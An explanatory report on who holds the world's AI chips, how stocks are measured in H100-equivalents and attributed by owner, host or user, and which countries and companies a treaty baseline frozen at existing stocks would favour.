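# Who holds the world's AI chips, and whom a treaty baseline set at existing stocks would favour

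## Grandfathering and how AI chips are counted

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend family. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a large model and need many more to run it for users, which is called inference. The stock of a company, a country or the world is the chips it has at a given moment, and its AI compute is the total computing capacity of those chips.

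Some proposed international agreements would limit this stock. A developer's compute largely determines how capable a model it can train and how many copies it can run, so a limit on chips would also limit AI development. Chips are also easier to police than algorithms. They are physical objects, and five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research organisation Epoch AI. A limit on chips would slow development without freezing it, because researchers could still find ways to do more with the same hardware.

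Any such limit needs a rule for the chips that already exist. Grandfathering lets those who held something before a rule took effect keep it, though newcomers may not acquire the same. A status-quo baseline applies this to quantities by setting each party's allowance at whatever it held on a chosen date. No party has to switch off any chips, so those with the most, whose signatures matter most, lose nothing they already have. But whoever had bought the most by that date keeps the lead, and the agreement protects it from competitors who might have caught up.

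Three invented holders show the effect. A has 70 units of compute, B has 10 and C has 5.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ratio A to B | Ratio A to C | Gap A to B | Gap A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 70 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 60 | 65 |
| Uniform 20% cut | 56 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 48 | 52 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

The uniform cut takes 14 units from A and only 1 from C, but it leaves every ratio unchanged, and A still holds 82% of the total. A percentage cut is therefore a status-quo baseline scaled down by a fixed proportion. The equal ceiling takes 50 units from A and nothing from B or C, and it lets both keep buying until they reach 20. A ceiling of 70 would take nothing from A and would still let the others catch up, if they could afford the chips.

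Whether ratios or gaps matter more depends on the risk one is worried about. In a race to train similar models, the ratio determines how much sooner A finishes. If some dangerous capability requires a minimum amount of compute, the absolute level matters. A cut from 5 to 4 might put that capability out of C's reach, while A, at 56, would remain far above the minimum.

### A common unit

The invented holders had identical units. Real stocks mix dozens of chip models, and a plain count of chips would treat very unequal machines as equal. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses everything in terms of one Nvidia chip, the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is

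H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second).

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so one million TPUv7s come to about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with American export rules and sold it in China. A quarterly sales table from Epoch AI converts 139,117 H20s into 20,807 H100e, or 0.15 each. If a treaty simply counted chips, a TPUv7 and an H20 would use the same allowance, although the TPUv7 is rated about fifteen times as fast.

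The "8-bit" in the definition is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number it handles. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic less precise but faster. On most chips, halving the digits doubles the speed, so the ratio between two chips is the same in 8-bit and 16-bit. The exception is chips without an 8-bit mode, for which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, uses the 16-bit speed. If such a chip matched the H100's 16-bit speed, it would count as one H100 in 16-bit but only half an H100 in 8-bit, because its 16-bit speed would be compared with the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. A party with many such chips would therefore want the treaty to use 16-bit.

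A chip's rated speed can also differ from its performance in use. Epoch AI regards the conversion to H100e as most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a model depends more on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and H100e is becoming a less accurate measure of capacity for that work. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a recent year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work at the end of the year as at the start. A holder limited to a fixed number of H100e could keep gaining capacity by replacing old chips with newer ones that have the same rated speed but better memory.

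Measuring chip stocks by power gives another total. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. An H20 draws up to 400 watts but supplies only 0.15 H100e, so matching one H100 with H20s takes about 2,700 watts, nearly four times as much. A count in gigawatts (GW) therefore enlarges the share of anyone with inefficient chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts China at about 5% of the world total in H100e and 11.5% in gigawatts. Power is an attractive measure for a treaty because inspectors can check a grid connection more easily than the contents of every server. But a party under a power limit could multiply its compute by replacing H20s with H100s, without drawing more power. The drafters would also have to specify whether the limit covers the chips alone or the whole site, since servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the consumption.

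### Whose chips they are

Even after the parties agree on a unit, they need an attribution rule to decide whose total each chip counts toward. The rule can go by the chip's owner, host country or user. Suppose an American cloud company owns chips totalling 100,000 H100e in a data centre in Abu Dhabi and rents all of them to an American AI developer.

Under the owner rule, the 100,000 chips count toward the United States, and toward the cloud company if the agreement also limits companies. Under the host rule, they count toward the United Arab Emirates. Under the user rule, they count toward the United States again, but toward the developer instead of the cloud company. If a Chinese company rented the same cluster, the chips would count toward China under the user rule, and the results under the other two rules would not change. All three countries could therefore claim the same chips if a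 large total helped them under the treaty, or disown them if it hurt them.

This kind of split already exists between companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds about 300,000 H100e. Under a national limit, the data centre would count towards the American total by any of the three rules, but a company limit would have to specify whether it counts towards the owner's total or the user's.

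The ownership rule can be hard to apply because developers and outside investors sometimes hold a data centre jointly with a technology company through a special-purpose vehicle. Epoch AI assigns such chips without strict legal criteria, which is fine for research but too loose to settle a treaty dispute. The host rule would give the Emirates an allowance for chips that others own and use. If the American company later moved its chips to the United States, the Emirates could use the freed allowance for new ones, while the United States might exceed its own limit.

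Use is the most relevant of the three to a safety agreement, but also the least stable. Leases change hands faster than buildings, and the same chips can be leased more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers. It also isn't always clear who the user is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service for its own customers, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue without controlling the machines. Counting that capacity as OpenAI's might raise its total by around 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

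### What the public counts rest on

No public register of AI chips exists, so every total is an estimate, and most estimates start from sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from computing hardware, divides it among chip models using management's remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China through October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which suggests that its estimates have the right order of magnitude but are too imprecise for enforcing a quota.

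The evidence for other designers is weaker. Estimates of Google's purchases must rely on the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, and Huawei's volumes come from outside analysts. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's chips. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

Sales records are most informative about buyers, so they suit the owner rule. The host rule can use customs records, which Epoch AI combines with data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up, as its *AI chips* describes. Some of the evidence on users comes from developers. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it used had 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into about 1.7 million H100e, nearly all rented.

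Researchers can also look for the data centres directly, but they find only part of the stock. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd very large sites known in July 2026 had a capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed compute, and some were still under construction. Coverage of China is worse, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats site-based figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds.

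All these methods are incomplete. The sales figures don't deduct chips that have worn out, and they omit unsold inventory, most of the smaller chip designers, and smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world total but about a third of China's. If a baseline were built on declared holdings, China could claim an allowance for those chips only by admitting to them.

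### The world total and the baseline date

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, fewer were in operation at that point, about 16 million H100e if the delay is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two. A treaty that counted only installed chips would therefore include between 60% and 80% of the capacity sold. One that also counted announced capacity, meaning chips or power promised for a future site, would include much more than 100%.

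A rough cross-check in gigawatts supports the total. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put a stock of more than 15 million H100e at over 10 GW for the chips alone. Scaling that up to 20 million H100e and doubling it to include the rest of the site gives about 27 GW, compared with approximately 30 GW in Europe 2031 for the start of 2026.

The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI's spending figures suggest that it would grow two- to threefold in 2026. Later data fit that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute vendors add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in a single quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

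At this pace, the choice of baseline date can matter more than the choice of rule. The world had 20 million H100e in late 2025. If that stock triples by the time an agreement enters into force at the end of 2026, a baseline set on that day lets holders keep all 60 million. A baseline set one year earlier lets them keep 20 million, and they must give up the other 40 million, two-thirds of the stock. If the stock only doubles, they must give up half under the earlier baseline. Each month's delay in the baseline date raises the permitted total by about 10% if the stock triples in a year and about 6% if it doubles.

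The baseline date also affects each party's share of compute, because parties' stocks grow at different speeds. If a party with 15% of the world's compute quadruples its stock in a year while the world total triples, its share rises to 15% × 4/3 = 20%. That party will press for a late date, and slower-growing parties will press for an early one. Announcing a date in advance encourages parties to buy as many chips as possible before it arrives. A date in the past removes that incentive but penalises recent buyers and obliges inspectors to reconstruct holdings from old records.

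A party gains from a baseline if its frozen share exceeds the share it would otherwise have reached. The party in the last example, frozen at 15% when it was on its way to 20%, loses five percentage points, which the other parties gain between them. This test measures only relative position. Even a party that gains share ends up with fewer chips under a freeze than it would have had if it was still growing, and a party might reasonably accept a smaller share in exchange for slower and safer AI development.

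The share a party "would otherwise have reached" is a forecast, so the effect of a freeze can depend on the year chosen for comparison. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of world compute, about 5% today, will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5% by 2031. A freeze at today's level would therefore leave Europe about three percentage points below its projected share for 2028, but almost level with its projected share for 2031.

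## The United States

The United States hosts more AI compute than the rest of the world combined. The most often quoted shares are 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which ranks second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) calculated both figures from a list of individual machines that were running in March 2025. The figures are now old and were imprecise to begin with, which matters for a treaty because a few percentage points decide whether a freeze would raise or lower the American share.

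### The source of the 75% figure

Pilz and colleagues defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus that, when it came online, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They searched for these systems by running automated Google queries for phrases like "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results, and they checked the candidates by hand. They added systems from company announcements, the Top500 (a public ranking of supercomputers) and Epoch AI's records of notable models. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched for systems in China.

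The search found about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. With older and rejected entries, the full list had 825. Before calculating national shares, the researchers removed 99 entries that mostly fell below the size threshold, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 doubtful ones and 113 that were still only planned. Among the remaining 470, American systems had a combined 850,000 H100e, Chinese systems 110,000 and European Union systems 50,000.

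These totals put the United States almost 8 to 1 ahead of China, whereas the shares of 75% and 15% put it only 5 to 1 ahead. Pilz and colleagues calculated the shares from 16-bit speeds, but their H100e totals use each chip's fastest mode, which for the H100 is 8-bit. The Chinese systems match about 190,000 H100s in 16-bit but only 110,000 in H100e, presumably because many of their chips lack a faster 8-bit mode. Measured in H100e, the same systems would give China a share of at most 11%.

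The sample covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and coverage varied by company and type of chip. The researchers found 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. They found at least a fifth of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The missing TPUs probably lowered the American share, and the missing China-market chips lowered the Chinese one.

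Pilz and colleagues still considered the national split broadly representative. Their main check was an outside estimate of China's total capacity, which implied that they had found 10–20% of it, about the same share as they had found worldwide. But coverage could still have differed between countries within that range. If they had found 10% of Chinese capacity and 20% of everyone else's, the true shares would be 65% for the United States and 26% for China. If they had found 20% of Chinese capacity and 10% of everyone else's, the shares would be 81% and 8%.

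Colossus, the Memphis data centre, then had 200,000 chips and accounted for almost a quarter of the American total. Without it, the American share would have been about 70%. In the same data, China's share peaked at 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether that peak was real or came from gaps in their sample.

Epoch AI has since retired the dataset and directs readers to its newer database of large data centres. The 75% figure is still cited, but its meaning has changed. In *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), analysts at the Japanese bank MUFG wrote that the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier AI compute, and labelled the data as estimates for 2025–26. Pilz and colleagues had measured where the machines were located in March 2025, and warned that location does not determine who owns or uses them.

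### Newer estimates by location

In the newest estimate, published on 27 October 2026, Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate uses customs records to track chips, so it doesn't depend on finding individual data centres. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article), and trade data can show where the chips go from there.

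何 also reports that the United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of compute is only slightly more than half as large, because its chips are slower on average.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, which fits a split of 72% to 10%. The Australian investment firm GSFM puts the American share at 93% in *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), but cites no source. That figure would leave 7% for all other countries, less than Epoch AI attributes to China alone.

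The American share is probably rising. Suppose the 72% covers chips sold up to mid-2026, and the world stock grew by 40–70% in the preceding six months, in line with annual growth of two- to threefold. If 78% of that growth went to the United States, its share at the end of 2025 was about 68–70%. A June 2026 baseline would then give it a share two to four percentage points higher than a baseline set six months earlier.

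### Hosting, owning and using

All these figures follow the host rule, and the owner rule would give the United States a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is slightly more than the 68–70% that the United States probably hosted at the time, and it excludes other American owners such as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave. The owned share can exceed the hosted share because American companies have more compute in foreign data centres than foreign companies have in American ones.

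The user rule is harder to apply to a whole country. Epoch AI's ownership database does not track who uses the chips. Foreign customers rent some capacity in American data centres, which lowers the American share under the user rule, and American developers rent some capacity abroad, which raises it.

Even a perfect record of customers would miss one way that American chips can benefit foreign developers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. If an American company runs a freely available Chinese model on an American cloud in Virginia, the owner, host and user of the chips are all American. Every rule therefore counts the chips toward the United States, even though their use extends a Chinese developer's reach.

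A status-quo baseline would give the United States a larger allowance if chips were counted by owner rather than by host country. American companies could then place allowed chips abroad without using up another country's quota, but host countries would have no allowance for chips on their own soil unless they bought some themselves.

### Rankings inflated by announced capacity

The estimates given so far cover chips that vendors have sold or owners have installed. A widely copied ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, gives very different figures: 39.7 million H100e for the United States, 23.1 million for the United Arab Emirates and 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia. China comes seventh with 400,000. The chart site Voronoi repeated these figures and put the total for the top ten countries at 79 million H100e.

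TRG Datacenters credited the Emirates with more compute than existed in the whole world. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. TRG took its numbers from 746 entries in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues had built, but it evidently did not remove the planned systems, which they had excluded.

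The underlying entries confirm this. Three planned projects in Abu Dhabi account for 22.75 million of the Emirates' 23.1 million H100e:

| Planned project | Power | H100e | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, phase 2 | 5,000 MW | 20 million | 2030 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 1,000 MW | 2.5 million | 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 200 MW | 0.25 million | 2026 |

The projects also overlap. The first phase of Stargate UAE is part of the 1,000 MW cluster, which is part of the 5,000 MW campus, so adding the three together counts the first phase's capacity three times.

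Converting power to compute raises the total further. Epoch AI had no chip count for the full campus, so it made what it called a very rough estimate from the stated power and completion year. Twenty million H100e on 5,000 MW is 250 watts each. Colossus, with H100s and similar chips, needed about 1,400 watts each, and at that rate the campus would hold only about 3.6 million H100e. The higher figure depends on far more efficient chips that would arrive around 2030, but it appears in a ranking for 2025.

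The American total of 39.7 million H100e also consists mostly of planned capacity. About half of it, 20 million H100e, comes from a single entry named "Meta $200B Campus Rumor", which Epoch AI marked as unlikely. Four other plans, for Meta in Louisiana, OpenAI in Texas, OpenAI and Microsoft in Wisconsin, and xAI in Memphis, add another 13.4 million. Pilz and colleagues found 850,000 H100e in operation, about 2% of the total.

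Counting planned projects inflates some countries' totals much more than others'. Nearly all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million H100e is planned, and a single proposal accounts for South Korea's 5.1 million. Chinese plans are much less visible. The Federal Reserve charted capacity planned through 2030 separately from existing capacity, and left China out of the planned figures for lack of information.

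If a treaty took its baseline from TRG Datacenters' ten-country table, the United States would receive 50% of the total, the United Arab Emirates 29% and China 0.5%. The United States would lose a large part of its share to countries that have announced a lot of capacity, and China would have every reason to refuse. Because announcing a data centre costs much less than building one, any treaty that counted announced capacity would also encourage governments to announce more.

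### A freeze compared with the forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 gives a rough forecast of regional shares in 2031 without a freeze, measured in gigawatts: just under 70% for the United States, about 15% for China, slightly above 5% for Europe and about 11% for everyone else.

The forecasters first estimated the world total by lowering an earlier projection from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to allow for bottlenecks in chip production. In their forecast, the total grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. As a check, they estimated how many chips the world's EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, could produce. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, it would support 390–430 GW, slightly more than the forecast requires. The check makes the world total plausible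 but doesn't test the national shares.

The forecasters estimated shares for Europe, China and the rest of the world, then assigned the remainder to the United States, so any error in the other three shares changes the American one. For Europe, they added up existing and announced sites. For China, they assumed a rise from about 11% to 15%, based on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. For the rest of the world, they listed large announcements in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates and India.

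The 11% for the rest of the world looks especially uncertain. The listed announcements add up to almost 24 GW, or 6% of the world total. The other 5% would have to come from smaller or future projects, and some of those listed may never be built. Policy could affect the shares as much as construction does. In an alternative scenario in which Europe triples its share to 15%, the forecasters expect the United States to lose about nine percentage points, leaving it with around 60%.

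Comparing the forecast with a freeze also requires today's American share in gigawatts, which Europe 2031 doesn't state. One rough estimate uses Epoch AI's customs data, which give the United States 72% of the world's compute and all countries outside China 90%. The United States therefore has 80% of the compute outside China, and also 80% of the gigawatts there if the chips are about equally power-efficient. Since China has 11.5% of the world's gigawatts, the American share of the world total would be about 71%.

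The other estimate uses the forecast's own starting point. Europe has about 5% today, and the forecasters expect the rest of the world to overtake it, which suggests that the rest of the world now has at most 5%. That leaves at least 78.5% for the United States.

| Share of world gigawatts | Frozen today, using customs data | Frozen today, if the rest of the world has 5% | Forecast for 2031 without a freeze |
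|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71% | 78.5% | 69% |
| China | 11.5% | 11.5% | 15% |
| Europe | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Rest of the world | 12.5% | 5% | 11% |

A freeze would therefore leave the United States with a share 2 to 10 percentage points higher than in the forecast. China would lose 3.5 points.

The lower estimate of the American gain is within the margin of error. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5% of world compute in gigawatts, which corresponds to 5% in H100e, but Epoch AI's customs data put China at about 10% in H100e. If the customs data are right, China probably already has more than 11.5% of the gigawatts. If it has about 14%, the American share today would fall to 69%, and a freeze would bring the United States no gain.

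### The cost to the fastest builder

A freeze would arguably hurt the United States most, because it is building fastest. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) see a brief opportunity for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A freeze would end that opportunity while American companies are spending at a record rate. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect the largest of these companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of American GDP. In July, Google raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to GSFM.

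The argument is clearly right in absolute terms. If the world stopped at 30 GW, the United States would keep about 21 GW on the customs-based estimate. Europe 2031 forecasts that it would otherwise have about 257 GW in 2031, so it would forgo about 236 GW. China would keep 3.5 GW and forgo about 52 GW, less than a quarter of the American loss.

The losses are much closer as a share of each country's forecast capacity. The United States would keep about 8% and China about 6%, so the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would rise slightly. An American company with half-built data centres would care about the lost gigawatts, but a government worried about a rival's military AI might care more about the ratio.

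But even the ratio could move the other way if the forecast is wrong. A country's share of the stock rises whenever its share of new capacity is larger than its share of existing capacity. The American share would fall to 69% in 2031 only if the United States took about 69% of all the capacity added until then. In the first half of 2026 it took 78% of new compute. If it kept taking 78% while the world stock grew twelvefold, its share would rise from 72% to between 77% and 78%, and a freeze today would leave its share more than five points lower than that.

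It is unclear from the spending figures which path is more likely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion in 2026, so the $670 billion is a little over two-thirds of the total, which is less than America's 72% share of existing compute. But the $670 billion excludes smaller American companies and includes money that the large ones spend abroad.

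The American pace may slow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the lead fragile because limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build in the United States. Money could also become a constraint. The five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they can keep up the pace only by borrowing, raising equity or drawing on reserves.

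On the other hand, the United States has some control over where new chips go. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, considers chip production the binding constraint on the buildout, which it sees as a source of American leverage. While chips are scarce, any chip the US government keeps out of another country is available to an American buyer. Pilz and colleagues expected the United States to stay ahead for at least six more years, partly because it could block exports to any country that threatened its lead.

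How much a freeze would constrain the United States also depends on the unit used. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved by about 34% a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, upgrades alone could more than quadruple a country's compute in five years under a fixed power limit. The United States has the best access to efficient chips, so a freeze in gigawatts, unlike one in H100e, would let it pull further ahead of China in actual compute.

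## The five American companies that own most AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. They are known as hyperscalers because they operate the largest fleets of data centres. A treaty baseline based on current ownership would give more than two-thirds of the world's permitted compute to these five companies, or to the US government, which regulates all of them.

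Epoch AI at first put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, probably because of a double count. Until April 2026, it counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle and among unlisted owners, which added about 1 million H100e to the world total. Lowering the total from 21 million to 20 million H100e raises the five companies' share from 68% to 71%.

The series ends with 2025 because the data for early 2026 were not yet final. Indirect evidence on later quarters is mixed. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But Nvidia told investors that other customers had led its data-centre growth in the three months to January 2026. Google also no longer receives every TPU, and Epoch AI expects the AI developer Anthropic to buy 10–20% of those produced in 2026.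 The five companies' share may therefore have stopped rising.

### What each company holds

| Company | AI compute owned, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.25–5.85 | 75% TPUs, 25% Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | not reported | mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | not reported | Nvidia and its own Trainium, about half each |
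| Meta | 2.3 | 1.87–2.84 | 80% Nvidia, 20% AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 | not reported | mostly Nvidia |

The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's work on chip users. Those for the other three come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch AI's central estimates without ranges. If Microsoft's figure is about as uncertain as Meta's, it holds between 2.8 and 4.3 million H100e. Network World names AMD as Amazon's outside supplier. This is apparently a mistake, because Epoch AI knows of no major purchases by Amazon from AMD but counts large ones from Nvidia.

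Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and it leads because of its own chip, the TPU. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that Nvidia supplied most of the other four companies' compute. Google's Nvidia chips alone amount to 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about half of Meta's total. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, but Epoch AI leaves these out because they have far fewer of them than Google or Amazon. But Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips and would presumably want a treaty to count them.

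### How the estimates work

Ownership is easy to determine for chips that a company designs for itself. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, since neither company is known to have delivered any to outside buyers by then. Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to determine, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute to many customers.

Epoch AI works out the total number of chips Nvidia sold from revenue and prices, then draws on what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers. In the quarters ending in January and July 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to its top five customers, a group that also includes Meta. The five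 companies' share had fallen, since adding Meta would have brought the 2025 figure to about 60%.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to divide Nvidia's revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sources and converts the result to shares of data-centre revenue, which made up 88% of Nvidia's total. This gives Microsoft about 21%, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

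These shares don't quite fit what Nvidia said about 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, so Oracle would have needed 13% to bring the four cloud companies to 50%. That would have made Oracle a bigger customer than Meta, although Oracle spent only half as much on capital equipment and buildings. Epoch AI therefore raised Amazon's and Google's shares to about 9% each and put Oracle's at 7–8%.

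Capital spending provides a further check, mainly for Microsoft and Meta, which buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. This is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check is much less useful for Google, which spends an unknown part of its budget on data centres for TPUs, and for Amazon, whose capital spending also covers warehouses.

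Converting revenue shares into chip counts requires an adjustment because large customers get discounts. Suppose the five companies buy half of all chips and pay 10% less than everyone else. If the full price is 100, they pay 90 and the average is 95, so each dollar buys them 95/90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as it would at the average price. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

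The ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a plausible value for each uncertain quantity, such as Nvidia's total sales or Meta's share of them, and calculates the holdings. The median result is the headline figure, and 90% of the results fall within the range. Epoch AI warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. For example, if Nvidia sold fewer chips than expected, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta would both fall, but Microsoft would stay ahead. Negotiators might therefore agree on each company's percentage of Nvidia's chips sooner than on the number of chips it owns.

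By this method, the hyperscalers own about 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their share of the world's total AI compute is higher, at 71%, because Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed.

### Where the estimates are weakest

The estimate of Oracle's holding before 2025 rests largely on a single figure from Omdia. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters. It could compare this with Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that serves OpenAI, where it estimates that about 250,000 H100e were installed by September. Half is a plausible share for Oracle's largest project, but the comparison would not reveal an error of 20% or 30%.

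The split between Amazon and Google is also uncertain. Both expanded their own chip programmes in 2025 and may therefore have bought less from Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either company, because each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. It also considers 15% unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

The Oracle figures show roughly how much such an error would matter. If 7–8% of Nvidia's sales came to 500,000 H100e in three quarters, each percentage point was about 67,000 H100e. If a company's true share was 5% instead of 9%, its purchases over those months were about 270,000 H100e lower than estimated. That difference is 5% of Google's total holding but 11% of Amazon's.

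Epoch AI made a larger revision in March 2026, when it cut its sales estimate for Amazon's own Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. Each Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, so the cut removed about 700,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Amazon is now thought to own. A treaty that had used the earlier estimate would have let Amazon buy that much more computing power.

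A company's chip holdings are much easier to estimate when it discloses more, as CoreWeave does. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a newer type of company that mainly rents out AI chips. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The 197,000 added chips used 290 MW, or 1,472 watts each including the rest of the server equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI converted the increase into chips, allowing for the higher power consumption of newer models, and arrived at 852,000 H100e, including some still waiting for power.

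CoreWeave's 90% range is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, which is only about 6% wide. Google's is 32% wide, and the gap of 1.6 million H100e between its low and high ends is larger than Oracle's entire holding. CoreWeave's range may be too narrow, since it depends on the assumption that the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. But at typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

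### Joint ventures, loans and leases

Even an exact chip count would not settle who owns the chips. Epoch AI tries to identify the company that controls the chips, and it advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, belongs jointly to xAI and outside investors, but Epoch AI counts it all as xAI's. Meta will also share ownership of Hyperion, a data centre it is developing. If a technology company owned 20% of a venture with 500,000 H100e and investment funds owned the rest, a treaty that assigned allowances by financial stake would give the company 100,000 and the funds 400,000, even though the company ran every chip. Assigning them by control would give the company all 500,000. The company would therefore argue for control before the baseline date, but for financial stakes later if it wanted to build more under its limit. To prevent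 this switch, the treaty would have to use the same test for setting allowances and for enforcing them.

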